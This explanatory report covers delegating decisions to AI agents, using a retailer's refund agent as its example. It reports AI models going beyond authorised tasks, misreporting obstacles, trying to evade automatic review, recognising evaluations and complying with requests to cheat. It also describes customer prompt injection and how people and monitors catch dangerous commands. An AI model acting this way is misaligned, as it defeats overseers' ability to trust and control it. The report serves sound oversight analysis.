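The next step is a parallel run, in which the agent works through new claims as they arrive, but its answers have no effect and clerks still make every decision. This exposes the agent to things the old files lack, such as this month's products and scams. OpenAI did something partly comparable before it released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a simulated deployment across more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get round an automatic review step, which Sol had tried to do in 5% of cases.

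A parallel run can't show what happens after the agent acts. If the agent would have asked for a second photograph, nobody learns whether the customer would have sent one, or what fraudsters will do once they discover which false claims the agent approves. To find out, the retailer has to let the agent settle a small share of live claims. The retailer should choose these claims at random, because the agent will look better than it is if staff pass along the easy ones.

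A small live share produces evidence slowly. At 1% of 10,000 claims a month, the agent would take two and a half years to settle 3,000 claims, while a parallel run gets through 3,000 in about nine days. Most of the evidence about accuracy therefore has to come from the parallel run, and the early live stage is mainly for showing how customers react.

Before each increase in the share, the retailer should write down which results would justify it and which would reverse it. Otherwise, a team that has spent six months on an agent can find a reason to continue in almost any result. Dixon says authority should depend on independently validated evidence, not on a system's reported confidence in its own answers. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting the AI's authority as evidence came in scored best when the AI was fragile, improving or good. When the AI was persistently poor, returning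 to the established process at once scored better. The scores come from Dixon's own measure of good governance, so they support the general idea of tying authority to evidence more than any particular schedule.

All this evidence applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. Anthropic divides an agent into the model, the harness of instructions and guardrails around it, the tools it can use, and the environment where it runs. The agent's behaviour depends on all four, so rewriting the refund policy in the instructions is a reason to test again, just as changing the model is. The second round can take less work, because the retailer can run the old and new versions on the same claims and ask people to examine mainly those where the answers differ. It also needs some claims that nobody has used to tune the agent, or it will measure how well its staff have fitted the agent to the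 test.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent handles *n* independent claims without a serious error. If its true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

With 300 clean claims, the bound is 1%. The retailer handles 10,000 claims a month, so even with this spotless record there could still be about 100 serious errors a month. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the retailer can't establish that from 300 claims. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 clean claims, which would still allow for about ten serious errors a month. The approximation is rough for small numbers. For the twelve flawless decisions mentioned earlier, it gives 25%, while the exact figure is 22%.

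One serious error raises the bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If it occurs among 3,000 claims, the bound rises to about 0.16%, and the retailer needs about 4,700 claims in total, with no further serious error, to get back to 0.1%. Treating the error as a teething problem and restarting the count is legitimate if someone has really changed the agent, but each restart is also another chance to pass by luck. An agent with a true serious-error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of getting through a batch of 300 claims without one, and a 22% chance of doing so at least once in five batches.

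Gathering this kind of evidence from 3,000 ordinary claims costs £9,000 if checking each one takes £3 of a clerk's time. It costs more if the clerk has to find out whether a jar was cracked before it left the warehouse.

The formula also assumes that future claims will resemble the tested ones, which can easily prove false. A new product line or a new kind of fraud would make part of the old record irrelevant. The test can also miss rare claims. If one claim in 2,000 involves a fire or an injury, a test on 3,000 claims will include one or two on average, and there is a 22% chance that it includes none. The retailer would know almost nothing about how its agent handles the claims that could do the business most harm. It can test the agent on a separate set of old or invented safety complaints and apply the formula to that set alone, with a much smaller *n*.

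The claims also have to be independent. If the 300 clean claims came in thirty batches of ten, each about a different faulty product, and the agent always treats claims within a batch alike, then it has passed only thirty tests and the bound is about 10%. This is a real concern because an agent's flaw repeats in every similar case.

The hardest assumption to check is that the agent behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had, and expects tests to become more misleading over time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that GPT-6 Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests even without faking good behaviour, and that faking can't be ruled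 out either.

We can't rule out that an agent recognises when it is being tested. That is a weak reason to distrust any particular model, but it undermines the 3/*n* bound. If an agent can recognise tests, 3,000 clean ones are evidence only of how it behaves when tested, and another 3,000 won't help. A parallel run on genuine claims is harder to recognise than an invented test, but an agent might still notice that its payments never arrive. The retailer should therefore also audit live decisions, without signalling to the agent which ones.

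### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

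Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which means stopping before the task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. The same persistence that leads an agent handling a refund claim to look up the delivery in a second database, which is diligent, may also lead it to log in to the courier's website as the customer, which is outside its scope. A test that counts only completed claims would reward the agent for either action.

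The decision is good evidence that a developer can find a more capable model less trustworthy, and that it will sometimes act on that at a commercial cost. It is weaker evidence that developers' tests can replace a customer's own. OpenAI wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results, and Jain's published remarks contain no failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell.

The problem continued with GPT-6.2 Astra, whose launch Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported less than two months later. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, said the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this failing in a separate section, "Blocker Deception". Yet the same model had the best result in an independent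 test by the start-up Gray Swan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that it exploited gaps in the scoring, instead of doing the task, at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios. A retailer that upgraded because of that result would get an agent that rarely games its targets, but might not notice that the agent had become less likely to mention the tracking page it couldn't open.

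### When people trust the system and keep control anyway

Even when the tests are good, their benefit depends on what staff do with the results. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) measured both trust and willingness to delegate. They showed seven short videos to 56 people at the Politecnico di Milano, most of them computer science students. For each video, participants answered a question about the order of events, saw an answer presented as the AI's, and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. They also chose what they would do with a similar task in future: reject the AI's help, use it and verify the output, or delegate fully.

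Across the 392 trials, trust and delegation had a rank correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always rise together. When a participant's trust was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about fifteen times higher. Yet people kept control in 172 (79.3%) of the 217 trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4. In the 175 trials with lower ratings, they delegated fully only three times.

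People chose full delegation in 12% of trials when they rated their trust at 3 and in 42% when they rated it at 4, a difference the 79.3% doesn't show. That figure also includes 26 trials in which people rated their trust at 3 but rejected the AI's help altogether.

More importantly, the participants only stated their intentions. They never had to do the future task, so choosing to verify took no effort. A clerk with a long queue spends minutes on every check and may well check less often than the students said they would. The participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and their choices had no consequences for anyone.

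A smaller result from the same study is more worrying for a firm that plans to give up control in stages. The odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by 22% with each successive task, or roughly threefold between the first task and the seventh. Trust did not show the same trend. Chiatti and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because they can't tell whether learning, growing comfort or fatigue explains it. If the result holds up, people can gradually delegate more without any new reason to, and a survey of staff trust would not detect the change.

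The study also gave half of the participants an editable diagram of what the AI had represented in the video. These participants were more inclined to delegate than the others, but their delegation did not match their trust any more closely. The groups were small and the estimate was very uncertain, but the result is a reason for caution about explanations and dashboards, which may make people more comfortable with a system without making them better at judging it.

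### After people see it make a mistake

Thirteen of the Milan participants were in groups shown deliberately wrong answers, and they were much less willing to delegate, even after allowing for their trust ratings. This fits a well-known line of research, but the sample is too small to add much to it.

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts, such as how well MBA students would do, and to choose whether their pay should depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had first watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, although it was more accurate than people and some of these participants had seen it outperform a person. They had also seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

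*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested a remedy. In one experiment, only about a third of participants chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust them a little. The size of the permitted adjustment made little difference, so people seemed to care more about having some control than about how much they had. Allowing adjustments also improved participants' forecasts on average, because more of them used the model. *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process and Their Impact on Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2022) replicated the effect and found that letting people influence the algorithm's inputs instead of its output reduced aversion much less.

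People don't seem to reject algorithms in general, however. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The preference weakened when the alternative was their own judgement. Experienced forecasters relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate. The risk of rejection is greatest with experts and with people who have just watched the system fail, and a pilot at the retailer will involve both.

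These experiments used numerical forecasts from simple models. A firm has a better reason than the participants did to react strongly to a single error, because its agent may be making the same error elsewhere. It is sensible to pause and find out which claims are affected. But a firm that abandons an agent with a 3% error rate and goes back to clerks with a 4% rate, because everybody heard about the agent's latest error, is repeating the behaviour that Dietvorst and colleagues observed.

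Their remedy also needs care. The retailer could let clerks raise or lower any partial refund by up to £5. This would limit the cost of bad adjustments, and the clerks would probably be more willing to accept the agent, even if its decisions were bad.

### Prudence or waste

Whether it makes sense to keep control despite high trust depends on what a check costs and what it could prevent. On an ordinary claim, the agent's errors cost the retailer an average of £1.20. A clerk who caught every error would still use £3 of her time to save that £1.20, so checking each claim is a waste even if skipping the checks makes her uneasy. On a large claim, the expected loss is £90 and her time costs £15. She should keep checking these claims, even if she likes the system, as long as she catches more than one error in six and doesn't introduce new ones.

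That calculation uses known error rates. Early on, the retailer has only an upper bound on the error rate, which can make checking prudent even on ordinary claims. Suppose, again for illustration, that a serious error costs £10,000. After 300 clean claims, a cautious retailer that plans for the upper bound of 1% faces an expected loss of up to £100 per unchecked claim. After 3,000 clean claims the figure is £10, and it doesn't fall to the £3 cost of a check until about 10,000. So a manager who says "I trust it, but I'm still checking" may be right in the first month and wrong by the end of the year. People who favour letting go tend to have the later stage in mind, and their opponents the earlier one.

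If the clerk takes the blame for a bad refund while the retailer pays for her time, she will verify claims that the retailer would rather she let through. Chiatti and colleagues suggest that people who feel personally accountable may keep overseeing a system even when they trust it highly. More evidence about the agent won't change the clerk's behaviour much, because she checks mainly to avoid blame. The retailer would have to tell her that she won't be held responsible for errors on claims it has decided to leave unchecked.

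Even then, it shouldn't stop checking altogether, because it would miss later changes in the agent or the claims. If nearly all of its claims are ordinary, checking every one costs about £30,000 a month, while checking a random sample of 300 costs £900. After one monthly sample with no serious errors, a serious error rate of 1% is still possible, but the monthly results can be combined for as long as the agent and the claims stay the same.

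## Setting the limits of delegated authority and naming who answers for it

Suppose the pilot goes well and the retailer decides to let its agent pay ordinary claims. The retailer can leave many limits unsaid with a new clerk, who already knows not to promise a customer free delivery for life or look up a neighbour's orders. It can't safely assume that an agent will respect limits nobody has written down, so it needs to set them out in a mandate.

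### Writing the mandate

The mandate states the agent's purpose, then sets separate limits on what the agent may read, change, spend and promise. An agent may need to see which card a customer used, but it has no reason to change it. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, a series on the behaviour of AI at work, gives an example from accounting. An agent could settle a small discrepancy on an invoice and pass an unusual one to a person, while a change to a supplier's bank details goes through a separate check that the agent doesn't control. A single setting for the whole job, such as "autonomous" or "human approved", would hide these differences.

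A short mandate for the retailer might look like this. The figures and the name are illustrative.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Give each customer with an ordinary claim the refund that the published policy entitles them to, and tell them truthfully why. |
| May read | The order, the delivery record, the customer's messages and photographs, and that customer's earlier claims. |
| May change | The status of the claim and the notes on it, but not addresses, bank details or the refund policy. |
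| May spend | Up to £100 per order and £200 per customer in any 90 days, paid only to the card or account that bought the goods. |
| Total limits | £13,000 a day and £350,000 a month across all customers. Once payments reach either total, further claims go to a clerk. |
| May promise | A refund that the payment system has already accepted, or a reply by a stated date. Nothing else. |
| Must refer upwards | Claims above a limit; any mention of fire, injury or legal action; suspected dishonesty; a missing fact; a customer who asks for a person; the 25th claim in a week about one product. |
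| Owner | Helen Marsh, head of returns. She or her deputy can suspend the agent at any hour without asking permission. |
| Ends | After six months, on any change to the model, instructions or tools, or as soon as the agent tries to get round a limit. |

The £100 limit applies to each order because a customer could otherwise claim for a £600 set of chairs one chair at a time. The daily and monthly totals limit the damage when small claims add up across many customers. In this illustration, the agent normally pays 7,500 refunds a month averaging £40, for a total of £300,000, or about £10,000 a day. Fraudsters discover that it pays £30 claims for missing parts without asking for a photograph, and they submit 5,000 over a month from different accounts. Each payment is well within the limits for an order and a customer, but together they cost £5,000 a day. The monthly total would stop payments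 on the 24th day, after the agent had paid about £117,000 in false claims, while the daily total would stop them on the first day, after about £4,300.

A slower fraud of £2,000 a day would stay under the daily total, and the monthly total would catch it only on the 30th day. Lower totals would catch it sooner, but they would send honest customers to a queue when the week after Christmas was busy. Ms Marsh can raise a total for such a week if she records why.

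The mandate names a person rather than a department because several parties shape what the agent does. A supplier built the model, the IT team connected it to the payment system, and the returns team wrote its instructions, so each can blame another when something goes wrong. "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running," Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make told ITPro. The owner must also be able to act. Naming Ms Marsh would achieve little if she had to call a meeting before she could stop payments.

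Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, explain why an AI agent can't answer for its own decisions. Holding someone responsible works only if they want to avoid punishment and remain the same individual over time, and nobody can guarantee that software will do either. They suggest treating AI as part of an organisation's structure, like its hierarchy or written procedures, which shape what people do but leave them accountable.

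### Putting the limits in the payment system

The retailer should have its payment system enforce the limits in this mandate, because written instructions can influence the agent but can't stop a payment. A model may misread its instructions or lose track of them in a long exchange, and a customer may write a message designed to override them, perhaps by posing as a manager who has raised the limit. If the payment system rejects any refund over £100, the agent can't issue one, whatever it has concluded. The payment system should also keep the running totals, since otherwise the limit would depend on the agent's own record of what it had spent.

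An outsider can trick an agent into misusing its valid credentials, which security specialists call the "confused deputy" problem. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine, reversible work. For high-stakes work, an agent would have access only during the task, and sometimes only with a person's approval. They also want permissions to specify operations as well as systems, so that an agent could, for example, read certain rows of the order database but not edit them. If monitoring detected suspicious behaviour, an automatic circuit breaker would immediately cancel the agent's access.

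Promises are harder to control than payments. The payment system can block a £500 refund, but not an email telling the customer that £500 is on its way. The retailer could require the agent to use approved templates to announce decisions, or hold back any message that mentions a sum without a matching payment. Both measures would make the agent less helpful to customers with unusual questions, and some careless promises would still get through.

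Hard limits also do nothing to make the refunds below them correct. For that, the retailer still depends on good instructions and on testing.

### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the refund agent asks a courier's agent whether a parcel arrived, and the courier's agent asks a third company's agent to compare the doorstep photograph with the address. The third agent misreads a house number, and the customer loses her refund. The retailer relied on the courier, which relied on the third company, which did not know that a refund depended on its answer.

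Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management theory for the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking critically about them. This zone is wide for AI agents, because they tend to comply with any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. In a long chain, each agent may pass on a request that looks harmless, and a small misunderstanding at the start can reach the last agent. The person who set the task can't reasonably audit an agent several steps away.

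In their proposal, whoever accepts a task stays accountable for all of it, including any part a subcontractor does. The retailer would hold the courier to its contract, and the courier would seek compensation from the photograph service. Each agent would check the next agent's work and pass a signed record back up the chain. Permissions would shrink at every step, so the refund agent, which can see the whole order, would give the courier's agent only the tracking number.

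Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". At set points in the chain of delegation, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person who set the task for new authority. This would prevent responsibility from becoming diluted without anyone noticing. An agent has no money of its own, so a firebreak works only if the company behind the agent can pay for the damage. They also suggest that agents put up a financial bond before they start work, which helps only if the bond is large enough to cover the damage.

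Much of what the proposal needs doesn't exist yet. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A2A, a Google protocol through which agents exchange tasks, accepts a task marked as complete without further verification. MCP, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, has no provision for liability or for restricting permissions along a chain of delegation. For now, the retailer would have to put most of these terms into ordinary contracts.

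How much the retailer can insist on depends on who runs the other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared systems with agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The retailer can suspend its own agents and negotiate conditions with the courier. If customers start sending their own AI agents to argue for refunds, it will control only its side of the conversation.

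### What a vague goal invites

The mandate's purpose contains no target. An experiment on dishonesty suggests that a manager should be careful about adding one, such as cutting refund costs by 10%.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people from one cent for reporting a dice roll of one up to six cents for a six, so participants could earn more by lying. Some reported ten rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a simple program. Among those who delegated, one group gave the program rules stating which number to report for each possible roll. Another group chose one of three sets of examples for it to learn from. A third group set a seven-position dial running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

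About 95% of participants were honest when they reported for themselves. About 75% were honest when they gave the program explicit rules, about 50% when they gave it examples, and about 15% when they used the dial. A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, had much the same results. Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to ask for cheating when they don't have to spell it out. To cheat with explicit rules, someone has to tell the program to report a two as a six, while with the dial she only has to express an interest in profit.

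The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so someone who chose at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, because Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they relabelled the dial and when they analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

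People then wrote instructions in ordinary English for both human and machine agents. In the dice task, people asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans, but the machines complied more often. When the instructions called for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. About half of the human agents refused and reported honestly, although this lost them money. In a second task, people declared income subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. The machines complied with around 60% of requests for full cheating in this task. Humans complied with roughly 25% to 40% of such requests across the two tasks.

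The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop three of the four models from cheating in the dice task. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instructions, worked best but usually didn't eliminate cheating. All four models are now old, and current ones may refuse more often, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to what a firm would see today, though the finding about people doesn't depend on the model.

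Delegation also does not worsen behaviour in every respect. In another experiment, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were as generous towards a partner who had chosen to hand a decision to a language model as they were when the model took over at random. However, that experiment tested how people treat delegators, not what delegators ask for.

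A respectable goal can amount to a request for dishonesty, as the retailer's 10% target shows. On £300,000 of monthly refunds, the target means saving £30,000, or 750 refunds of £40. At an illustrative error rate of 3%, the agent makes 300 mistakes on 10,000 claims. Even if every mistake were a false claim paid, correcting them all would save only 300 refunds. To reach the target, the agent would have to refuse or underpay honest customers, which the manager would probably never ask for in writing.

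A better mandate describes the correct decision, as the retailer's does, and treats any saving as a by-product. If the firm does want a cost target, the manager should write down how she expects the agent to meet it, so that she has to consider what she is asking for. The instructions attached to each claim should also ban specific acts, such as telling a customer that a claim is too late unless the order date proves it.

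### The person nearest the mistake

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame for behaviour she had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, although a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology rather than the driver.

During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish objects to an account that includes the operators' errors but leaves out those of the designers and managers.

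Her more recent example is closer to supervising an AI agent. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have prevented the collision. The local police chief nevertheless suggested within days that Uber was unlikely to be at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver had been looking down, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

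Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The machine's operators could not have known about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame immediately after a highly publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how common the problem is.

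The retailer would create a moral crumple zone if it gave a clerk forty seconds to approve each refund and then disciplined her for the false ones. She can fairly answer for a decision only if she had the information to spot the error, the time to look and the authority to refuse. Donna Wilczek of the invoicing company Basware similarly argues in ITPro that the executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee answers for the decisions she is actually able to make. At the retailer, Ms Marsh would answer for the limits and the clerk for the claims the agent refers to her.

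A named owner can also become a crumple zone. If the finance director sets the agent's limits and Ms Marsh hears about them afterwards, the mandate only identifies her as the person to blame. She needs a say in what the agent may do, as well as the power to suspend it.

### Who pays when the agent is wrong

A customer can claim against a company without working out which employee was at fault. After a death in the family in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which ruled out applications after the trip, and Air Canada refused the refund.

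Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, called this "a remarkable submission" in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

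Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada ruling came from a tribunal, not a court, but takes it as a reminder that companies stay liable for their AI tools. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a post on Barry Sookman's blog, calls the ruling an incremental development because the law had previously concentrated on pre-programmed tools. The ruling is also narrower than its reputation. It rested on Air Canada's failure to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which was negligence, so a firm that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence. Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it but never submitted the relevant ones, so the tribunal didn't have to decide whether such terms would work.

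The ruling makes it difficult for a company to claim that its AI system is responsible instead. The chatbot had no power to spend money, but it cost the airline money by making a promise, so the retailer's mandate limits promises as well as payments. If the model was defective, the retailer might recover some of a loss from its supplier, but the customer can still claim against the retailer.

### Decisions that the law keeps for people

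Compensation isn't always enough, because the law sometimes requires a person to take part in the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by other legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. A firm that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Refusing a £40 refund is probably not significant enough, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud could be.

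A firm can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off the system's recommendations. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In effect, the court looked at who held real authority. Britain, where the retailer would probably be based, replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules permit more automated decisions but keep the right to human intervention, and they count a decision as automated unless a person was meaningfully involved.

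Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough independent checking. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. A refund agent isn't on the list, but a system the retailer used to monitor and rank its clerks probably would be.

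California has gone further on dismissals with the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. The Act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer that relies "primarily" on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't do so, or finds the result inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied mainly on an automated system, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Both articles give 1 July 2027 as the Act's starting date.

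National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, which gives the date as 1 January 2027, offers an example in which an AI system reviews timecards and flags an employee as chronically absent. The reviewer opens his file and finds that he is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag against him. The reviewer has to look for evidence that could prove the system wrong, rather than just sign off on its output. The example doesn't show whether reviewers do catch such errors.

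The law doesn't define "primarily relies", and employers will probably test the phrase's meaning in court. The law is also narrower than the version Newsom vetoed in 2025, which covered hiring and promotion as well. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that the state's labor commissioner, attorney general or local prosecutors can enforce it. If the retailer had staff in California and used software to score clerks on how often they wrongly overruled the agent, it couldn't dismiss the lowest scorer based on that score alone.

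## Arranging human review that catches errors

Under the retailer's mandate, the agent pays ordinary claims alone and leaves large ones to staff. Suppose the retailer now wants the agent to decide the large claims too, with a person checking each decision before the money goes out. The reviewer's usefulness depends on her catch rate, the share of wrong decisions she stops. Few firms know their own reviewers' catch rate, and in one large recent test it was very low.

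Reviewers catch fewer errors when they have to approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, because their attention declines. This is called approval fatigue. They also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept the agent's answer too readily, which can affect their first decision of the day as easily as their last. Experts are susceptible too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

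### Five arrangements

A firm can place a reviewer at several points in an agent's work. At the retailer, the options might look like this:

| Arrangement | At the retailer | When a person can stop an error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A clerk confirms every refund | Before each payment | Attention falls as requests pile up |
| Approve a plan | Ms Marsh approves how the agent will treat 400 claims about one faulty grinder | Before the first payment | The agent may carry out a good plan badly |
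| Check a sample afterwards | A clerk re-examines 300 settled claims a month | After payment | Most wrong decisions stand |
| Watch and interrupt | A supervisor follows the payments and can suspend the agent | During a run of payments | A single payment is over before she sees it |
| Let a second AI approve routine actions | Another model passes ordinary refunds and sends doubtful ones to a clerk | Before payment, if the model flags the claim | The model may repeat the same mistake every time |

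At the agent's illustrative error rate of 3%, a monthly sample of 300 ordinary claims would contain about nine errors, and about eighteen if the rate doubled. Sampling is therefore a good way to notice a change in the error rate, but it doesn't help a wronged customer whose claim isn't in the sample.

Watching an agent as it works suits long jobs better than quick ones. A supervisor can't interrupt a refund that takes two seconds, but she can suspend the agent when payments for one product suddenly triple. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents interact, oversight can be overwhelmed before people can intervene.

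Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or halts a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient. Systemic oversight examines results over days or weeks and leads to changes in the system or the work around it, as when a designer notices that the AI's accuracy is drifting. A firm that relies on approvals alone has nobody looking for patterns. A clerk who confirms refunds one at a time would probably never notice that customers writing in a second language get more wrong answers.

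Some firms already mix these arrangements. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the IT services company Cognizant, describes requiring a person to approve some transactions for legal, regulatory or ethical reasons, while letting agents make more of the other decisions as trust grows. One agent can also check another's work and refer a particular transaction to a person.

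### Approvals in Claude Code

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code requests the user's approval before it runs most commands or changes files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The gap between the approval rates for plans and individual requests suggests that people read plans but often don't read individual requests. Other explanations are possible. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if that share were harmless, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. Many users also prevent requests from appearing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or told the tool to stop asking about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started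 with the checks bypassed.

To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the tool replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

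Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic also ran the same commands through its automated check, a second AI model meant to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 937, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more requests, while the automated check's rate stayed flat.

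The testers would have added almost nothing to the automated check. The check stopped 800 commands that people had approved, while people stopped six that it had let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6% of the total. People caught about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. Six is a small number to draw conclusions from, but a firm should not assume that a person will catch whatever the software misses.

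Fatigue only partly explains why human reviewers caught so few dangerous commands. Testers approved about 83% of them even before they had seen many requests. A firm that only cut the number of requests might get its reviewers back to catching about 17%, which is still poor.

### How far to believe the figures

Anthropic sells the tool, paid for the study and wants customers to let Claude work for longer without interruption. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose company's live database is at stake. But they knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful than usual. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

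The fall from 17% to 5% could have another explanation. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

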